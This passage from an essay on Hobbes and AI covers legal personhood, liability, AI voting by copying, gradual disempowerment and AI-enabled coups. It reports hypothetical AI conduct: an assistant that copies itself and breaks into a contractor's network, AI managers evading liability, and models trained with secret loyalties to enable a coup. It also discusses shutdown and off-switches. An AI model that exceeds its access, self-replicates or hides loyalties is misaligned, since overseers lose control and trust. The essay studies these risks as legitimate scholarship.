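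If the agent was a representative, OpenAI is responsible for the damage because it deployed the agent, whether or not it could have foreseen the damage. Hobbes's rule about exceeding a commission would make the agent alone responsible. That would be worse for Australia, because its claim would be against something that owns nothing.

Australia could not treat the break-in as an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is American. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as a state's only in special cases, such as when the company exercises governmental authority or the state directs its conduct. But suppose an American intelligence service had deployed the same agent with the same instructions, and it had broken into the same portal. The break-in would then be an act of the United States if lawyers extend the rule about disobedient officials to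 software, as Fleming's argument implies they should.

### Human control of military decisions

Governments could try to prevent responsibility gaps by requiring a human to take part in every important decision. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Trump said that both sides wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

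A state can bind itself without putting anything in writing. In 1933 an international court ruled that Norway was bound by an answer about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation in 1919. The minister had, however, written down what he said. Bessent was describing a promise whose terms neither government has published.

Much would depend on what "involved" means. If a system proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and ten officers are on duty at any time, each target gets

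24 × 60 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

of one officer's attention. With a single officer on duty it gets less than a minute and a half. He is involved in every decision, but he can hardly check the evidence for any of them.

On Fleming's theory, the state would owe compensation for a mistaken strike whether or not an officer had approved it. The officer's approval matters more to a criminal court, which must find a human being with a guilty mind. But an officer who had ninety seconds and good reason to trust the system may not have a guilty mind. A rule that requires only his approval could produce the reverse of what Filler fears, by giving commanders a junior officer to blame for a decision he had little chance to examine.

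### The bridge's owner

A legislature could make an AI system a person by fiction simply by declaring it one. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could do this today, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. In his account, a legal system may grant personhood because it is useful, as it is with companies, or because the entity deserves it for its own sake, as human beings do. He finds neither reason sufficient yet for AI systems.

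Proposals to make AI systems legal persons differ mainly in who would supply the authority and the money, as the owner does for the bridge in Hobbes's example.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" and make good any damage they caused. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer of a driverless car could then tell victims to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing. The Parliament had also proposed an insurance fund, with contributions from manufacturers and users. That would solve the problem, but the fund could pay victims without the car being a person. Chesterman would rather require developers to oversee their systems, keep the code traceable and set money aside to cover possible harm.

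He mentions that some lawyers have found a model in Roman slavery. A slave was not a legal person, but his master could let him trade with a fund called a *peculium*. Those who did business with the slave could generally sue the master for up to the value of the fund. Slaves could therefore conduct trade backed by assets without being legal persons, though denying them personhood was indefensible.

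Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* with the practical difficulty of knowing which AI did something. They imagine a man who lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to approving the plan. It isn't clear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

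Arbel and colleagues' solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems. A contract without the certificate would not bind the company, just as a signature from outside the approved list would not have bound Greece. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to obey the law in order to keep the company's property. They also expect a manager to share control only with systems whose goals match its own, which would lead each company to behave like a single agent.

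The certificate suits contracts better than break-ins. A supplier can refuse to deal with an AI agent that has no certificate, but an agent that enters a portal through a weak password doesn't have to show one. And a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an A-corp with £50,000 can save £20,000 by skipping a safety check, with a one-in-ten chance of causing £1 million of damage. If it had to pay in full, its expected bill would be

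0.1 × £1,000,000 = £100,000,

and it would do the check. In fact it can lose only its £50,000 and the £20,000 it has saved, so its expected loss is

0.1 × £70,000 = £7,000,

and it would skip the check. Companies run by humans have the same incentive, which is one reason why governments make many of them buy insurance.

An AI system might also have no owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner's death. If it does harm, there may be nobody to sue. They recommend borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the system's money or software. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could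 be sued without having the right to vote.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the law on seized property differently. American courts have heard cases with names like *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but no judge thought the casks had rights or duties. Such cases let a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. If that is correct, a court could seize an ownerless system's money without making the system a legal person. Seizing its software might achieve less because software, unlike a ship, can have copies elsewhere.

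Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates a fictional person, such as a company, but only recognises a natural person, who already exists. It does so by giving her what the United Nations calls a legal identity, usually through a birth certificate. They argue that when a country makes a river a legal person, the person is really an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river. Some future AI systems might need a legal identity rather than fictional personhood, because people may want to marry companion robots or leave them money, which the law does not allow with objects.

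Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, opposes both kinds. He predicts that legal personhood would protect AI companies from lawsuits and add to their political power. He also fears that it would make relationships with chatbots respectable, at the expense of marriage and family, and harden attitudes towards people with disabilities. He would treat AI as a tool and hold its makers liable under the ordinary law on defective products. If courts come to regard AI as more independent than a tool, he would have them follow cases about animals, such as one in which a New York court refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons because they cannot bear legal duties.

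The table compares the sources of authority and money in these proposals.

| Proposal | Who authorises what the AI does | Whose assets pay for harm |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Its users | An insurance fund that manufacturers and users pay into |
| Chesterman | The person or company using it | Theirs, with money set aside in advance |
| Arbel and colleagues | Human owners, through an AI manager | The company's, and sometimes the owners' |
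| Leibo and colleagues, for an ownerless AI | Nobody still alive | Whatever the AI holds |
| Alexander and colleagues, for an AI with a legal identity | The AI itself | Its own |
| Ehrett | Its makers or users | Theirs, as with any other product |

Ehrett's warning about lawsuits applies most strongly to an electronic person with no insurance. It applies less strongly to an A-corp, which must have human owners whom a court can identify, but it still matters if the company's assets are small. His remedy, product law, works well when a product has a defect, but the drones that attacked the refugees may not have had one.

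### An off-switch in the company register

People who worry about dangerous AI often oppose giving it rights, because rights might stop anyone from switching it off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that this cannot be a problem for an AI system whose personhood is that of a company. The state creates companies and can dissolve them, so in their view the off-switch is "already in place".

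The state has the right to dissolve a corporation, and Hobbes would have agreed, since he called dissolution a "capital" penalty for one. But dissolving a company removes its name from a register and does not stop a computer. When Parliament dissolved the East India Company, the army the company had built up was still in India, under the Crown's command. An AI system might likewise keep running on servers in another country after its company is dissolved. The power to dissolve is useful if a court can also seize the money that pays for those servers, or if the people who run them obey the court.

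Alexander and Simon argue that switching off an AI system that the law recognised as a natural person would not destroy it if a copy of its software and memory were kept. They compare this with quarantine or detention before trial, which the law already allows for public safety even though the people confined have rights. They think deleting the system would need a much stronger justification.

Comparing a switched-off system to a patient in quarantine may make switching it off seem too mild. The patient knows roughly when she will get out, but a government could leave a system off for a century and still say it had not killed the system. A time limit or regular reviews would meet this objection, provided somebody had a duty to ask for them.

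### Artificial authors

Hobbes thought children could become authors once they could reason, but he never suggested that an inanimate thing, such as a bridge, could become one. If an AI system could be an author, it would be a member of the state, and its consent would help make the government's acts legitimate.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that this is possible in principle. They use a test from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone with two moral powers counts as a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, which lets a person understand fair terms of co-operation and act on them. The second is a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain.

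Rawls wanted a definition that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Since people disagree deeply about what consciousness is and what could have it, a state that required consciousness would impose a disputed doctrine on some of its citizens. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current AI system has the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them by accident. Someone would have to design a system to have them and to keep them over a long period.

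A liberal who accepts this argument could add sentience to Rawls's test, abandon the test, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or treat them as persons but rethink what they and humans owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cautiously prefer the last option.

Many people will object that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that humans owe each other far more than sparing each other pain, and that pigs are treated badly even though everyone agrees they can feel. This shows that sentience is not enough to make something a person, but the objection was that it is necessary. They have a better reply in cases where people wrong someone who never feels it, such as breaking a promise to a friend after his death. Yet the friend once cared about the promise, and it is hard to say whether a system without feelings could. Alexander and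 Simon, who also discuss which AI systems might be natural persons, note that the usual criteria include sentience, so a system without feelings could be an author by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test and property by the usual one.

Hobbes's settlers authorise a governor because any of them could kill another while he sleeps. A system with copies in six countries has much less to fear from its neighbours, so it has less reason to make such an agreement or keep it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that artificial persons should not have exactly the same rights as humans, partly because the two differ in what they need to survive and why they co-operate.

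It would also matter who designed the system's values. If a company trained a million artificial citizens to admire a particular party, the government would learn more from their votes about the company than about the citizens. Parents influence their children's politics too, but each parent has only a few children, and most children grow up to disagree with their parents about something.

### One AI, how many votes?

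The ease of copying software makes it even harder to give machines an equal vote. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in *robot rights rule* (2015) that humans have a right to have children and a right to take part in government. If a sentient machine claimed both, it could copy itself and demand a vote for every copy. Calo asked which right people would take away.

Suppose a town of 10,000 human voters splits 5,200 to 4,800 over a new airport. An AI citizen on the losing side makes 400 copies of itself the night before the poll. With its own vote and theirs, the result is

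4,800 + 401 = 5,201 against 5,200,

and the town gets the other outcome. The human voters have kept their votes, but anyone who can pay for enough computers can now outvote them.

The town could make each copy wait eighteen years, as children do. That would prevent a surprise, but not a plan made eighteen years in advance. It could forbid copying, which would severely restrict a being that works by running many copies at once. Or it could deny artificial persons the vote and protect their interests in some other way. That would fit Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's wish to rethink what different kinds of persons owe each other, but the case for it would resemble the arguments men once used to deny women the vote.

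Elections to the City of London's council offer a partial precedent for giving votes to artificial persons. Businesses may appoint voters, and a firm with more workers may appoint more voters. The rule works because the workers are human beings whom the council can count and whose number cannot double overnight.

Giving each family of copies a single vote looks fairer because it removes the advantage of copying. But copies that have spent ten years in different jobs may no longer agree about the airport. They would need a representative to cast their vote, and if they chose one by majority, the side that had copied itself most often would win.

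## What states need people for, and what changes when machines replace them

Artificial voters could outnumber human ones by copying themselves. Human votes could also lose their influence in a country with no artificial voters, if the government no longer needs its voters for anything else. Hobbes had a low opinion of elections, but he thought every ruler depends on his subjects.

### Who forces the army?

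In *Behemoth*, Hobbes wrote that the power of the mighty "hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". One speaker in the dialogue asks what can make men obey the laws if they do not know their duty. An army could, but then "what shall force the army?" A king can use soldiers to frighten everyone else, but enough of the soldiers must obey him for some other reason, perhaps because they think they ought to or because each expects the others to obey.

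Chung and Schiff's *AI and the Social Contract* (2025) reads Hobbes as basing a sovereign's legitimacy on his capacity to command, whether or not his subjects recognise his right to do so. *Behemoth* suggests that this capacity is hard to separate from recognition, because a sovereign whom nobody recognises has nobody to enforce his commands. An army of machines would enforce them even if nobody recognised his right to rule.

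In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes advised sovereigns to have the people taught why they should obey, because people who obey only from fear of punishment will resist once they feel strong enough. He also held that a sovereign with weak subjects is weak himself, so the good of the two "cannot be separated". A king who ruins his people will have less to tax and worse soldiers. Hobbes gave subjects no way to hold such a king accountable, so their main protection was the king's own interest.

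Subjects also have some liberty to refuse orders. In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that a man who authorises all the sovereign's actions has not promised to kill himself or anyone else on command. He must carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order only if refusing would defeat the purpose of sovereignty, which is peace at home and defence against enemies. Otherwise he may refuse, although the sovereign may still put him to death for it. A conscript does no injustice if he sends a capable soldier in his place, but a volunteer must stay and fight, and so must everyone who can bear arms if the country needs them all.

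Under the rule about substitutes, a conscript may without injustice refuse any order to fight if a robot can always take his place. But his refusal then no longer deprives the sovereign of anything.

### Controls that nobody designed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that modern governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI could gradually remove this need.

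People control a government explicitly, through elections for example. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit controls may matter more. These come from the government's need for people, and they work whether or not anyone means to use them. A government that depends on taxes gains when people are healthy, skilled and in work, and one that needs police officers has to be careful how it treats their families.

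Suppose a government spends €10 billion a year on technical colleges, which raise people's earnings by €30 billion, and it takes 40% of the increase in tax:

€30 billion × 0.4 = €12 billion.

A finance minister who cared only about revenue would keep the colleges open. If AI did most of the work and the colleges raised earnings by only €3 billion, they would bring in €1.2 billion in tax, and the same minister would close them. The colleges would then depend on voters who wanted them for other reasons.

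The implicit controls also back up the explicit ones. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who side with the opposition. It would risk much less if AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines guarded the ministries. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep voting even then, while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

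This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked. A state may adopt AI because its rivals have, because AI costs less than officials, or because AI does not take bribes or build a following of its own. A guaranteed income, paid for by taxing AI, would protect people's standard of living but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Runciman's fear that states and AI might co-operate and leave people out could come true in this way without any hostility towards people.

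### A coup without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to help him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways that people trying to seize power could use AI to get around this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to later models, which an army might eventually buy. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to design weapons or break into the army's systems. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

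Rulers have long wanted soldiers loyal only to them. Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them as janissaries, who were meant to serve the sultan alone. The janissaries developed interests of their own, and in 1622 they deposed and killed Osman II. Machine soldiers might never develop such interests, which would remove one of the few checks on a ruler with a private army.

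Particular people carry out a coup, perhaps on a particular day, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen over decades under honest ministers. To prevent coups, Forethought recommends that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties and that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers. These measures would not help if the state no longer needed its people's taxes. But a coup would be harder to reverse if the state had already stopped needing people's work, because their strikes would no longer hurt the government. Schmitt worried about parties capturing the machinery of the state, but in his day a party still needed the people who ran it to keep working.

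### What oil did to governments

States funded by oil are the closest existing parallel to states funded by AI, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Allowing for income and other differences, he estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points on an eleven-point scale of democracy. He found some evidence that oil governments kept people quiet with low taxes and generous spending, and that they spent more on their security forces.

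Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that such a comparison misses. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back to 1800 for some. In 2011 they reported that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. Three years later Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered moves to democracy, but only since the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, and governments became independent of their taxpayers only after they had taken over the oil.

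Laura Paler tested the link between tax and accountability in an experiment with 1,863 people in the Indonesian district of Blora. She led some of them to think of the district's revenue as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the local government.

AI could have a larger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and police. But the effect would also depend on who gets the money. A country whose firms rent AI from abroad might lose income tax without gaining much in its place, which would make its government poorer, not more independent. And oil did not end democracy in Norway, where voters had controlled the government for decades before anyone found oil.

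*Position* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should pass a "token tax" on the use of AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Their rulers share out a good deal of oil money, though they allow little opposition. A token tax would pay for services that people need, but it is also the kind of income that makes a government independent of them.

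### Mass armies and the vote

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that huge armies became possible in the nineteenth century because railways could move and feed them, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. If governments gave people the vote because they needed them as soldiers, voting rights should have spread in the nineteenth century and come under pressure in the late twentieth.

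British law supports a link between military service and the vote. The Representation of the People Act 1918 raised the electorate from about 8 million to about 21 million. It let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and took the vote from most conscientious objectors for five years. But a conscript army was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had almost no army, while Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and did not elect a national parliament until 1906.

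Fear of revolt has also led governments to make concessions. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the farm workers' riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies in 1830 and 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the next year. This evidence applies fairly directly to AI, because a government that could use AI to predict and stop every riot would have less reason to make concessions.

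The second half of the prediction has failed so far. In 1971 Americans lowered the voting age to 18, largely because the army was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote. Once people have the vote, they can use it to protect their right to it, and politicians who won under the existing rules seldom want to change them. This is the best historical evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it is limited because the government still needed 18-year-olds as workers and taxpayers.

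### When soldiers refuse

On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired into a crowd in Petrograd and killed dozens of people. They talked overnight about what they had done, and in the morning they refused to go out again, shot their commander and went to persuade the neighbouring barracks to join them. By one count, about 10,000 soldiers had joined the revolt that morning and nearly 67,000 by evening. The tsar gave up his throne three days later.

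The soldiers could refuse because they had a night to think, and the revolt spread because each man who joined made it safer for the next. Many were recent recruits who also dreaded being sent to the front. Machines would have none of these motives unless someone built in a substitute.

Petrograd fits a wider pattern. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They think one reason is that soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when nobody is shooting at them.

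But human soldiers have often obeyed orders to kill civilians. On 13 July 1942 a German police battalion received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. Its commander, in tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at first, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and other officers carried out the order.

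These cases show that human refusal offers some protection, but not reliably. A ruler who plans a massacre has to consider whether his troops will obey, and this has presumably prevented some massacres, though nobody can count how many.

### Can people keep power that nobody needs them to have?

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Most no longer work, and they do not fight and cannot strike, yet politicians court them. According to The Spinoff, people of retirement age made up 26% of New Zealand's voters in 2023 but only 21% of its adults. The Spinoff also reports that when Andy Burnham was about to become British prime minister, his first promise was to keep the "triple lock", which raises the state pension every year by at least as much as prices or wages.

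Pensioners keep their power, however, in states that still need other people. The officials who count the ballots and the soldiers who accept the result have parents, and expect to grow old themselves. The example of pensioners shows that some people can keep their vote without being useful to the state, but not that a whole population could.

A more serious objection is that being useful has never protected people very well. Louisiana's planters depended on Black workers but could get their labour without giving them a say. After the state adopted a new constitution in 1898, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 to about 1,300 by 1904. Usefulness gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive and working, but it secures political rights only if people can withhold what the ruler needs.

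Published replies have mostly defended the explicit controls. Arbel and colleagues expect political remedies to work because humans will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Their argument assumes that the vote will keep its force, which is the point in dispute, but it is a good reason to use the vote early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without losing power to it. They keep meaningful control as long as their institutions can challenge what AI does and change the arrangements, and the existential danger is losing this ability for good. By that standard, a country could hand its benefits office to AI if parliament could still take it back, which would require keeping some people who knew how to run it.

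*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. If mass unemployment led to sabotage or a ban on new data centres, progress might stop before governments could manage without their citizens. That is possible, but a government at odds with a rival state would have strong reasons to keep developing AI.

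*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that citizens have always had too little time for self-government, and that machines could give them more by taking over productive work. Athenian citizens had time for assemblies and juries partly because they owned slaves, and an automated economy could free people's time without enslaving anyone. But poor Athenians also rowed the warships on which the city's power depended, and a critic of the democracy in the fifth century BC gave this as the reason they had so much say in government. If he was right, Athens is evidence that free time alone is not enough to sustain self-government.

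People might also come to need the state less. FAI's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay by a self-described classical liberal, welcomes the possibility that AI will one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new kinds of political order. People would still need protection from each other, and whoever controlled the machines that provided it would have much of a sovereign's power.

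### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If soldiers protect people by refusing orders, engineers could try to build machines that refuse orders too. Forethought recommends that military and government AI follow the law, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Arendt's remedy for criminal government was for officials to withdraw their support. If machines replaced those officials, the remedy would depend on which refusals a supplier had built in and whether a later government removed them.

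Copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, which can help or harm. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of refusing. The chance that all ten go along with it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If ten drone units all run the same model, and the model has a one-in-five chance of refusing, the plot gets through with a probability of 0.8. With three independently built models, each of which the plot needs, the figure falls to

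0.8³ ≈ 0.51,

which is why it helps to buy from several suppliers. But if engineers could make a single model refuse 99 times in 100, it would be a better safeguard than the ten officers.

It is hard to specify what the machine should refuse. Courts expect human soldiers to disobey obviously criminal orders. In 1956 Israeli border police shot nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they had not heard of, and the judge said that an obviously criminal order has a black flag flying over it. A machine might learn to recognise cases like that, but the orders in a coup can look ordinary, such as sealing off parliament because of a bomb threat. As Forethought notes, a leader could also use AI to write legal justifications that a machine would accept.

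Armies may not want machines that can refuse orders, because a general who fears that his drones will refuse a lawful order in battle will prefer ones that obey, especially if the enemy's do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one for states to negotiate. It suggests that each side may be safer if humans keep authority over both sides' weapons. It also asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can leave room for humans to disobey, which matters if some officers remain but the system can carry on without them.

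A machine built to obey the law must also have a way to determine whose law to obey. In 1642 the English king and Parliament each claimed the king's authority, and a law-abiding machine would have had to choose between them. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies, and armed Nazis stood in the chamber. A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders would have had to determine whether that vote was valid before it could identify which of Hitler's later orders to refuse.
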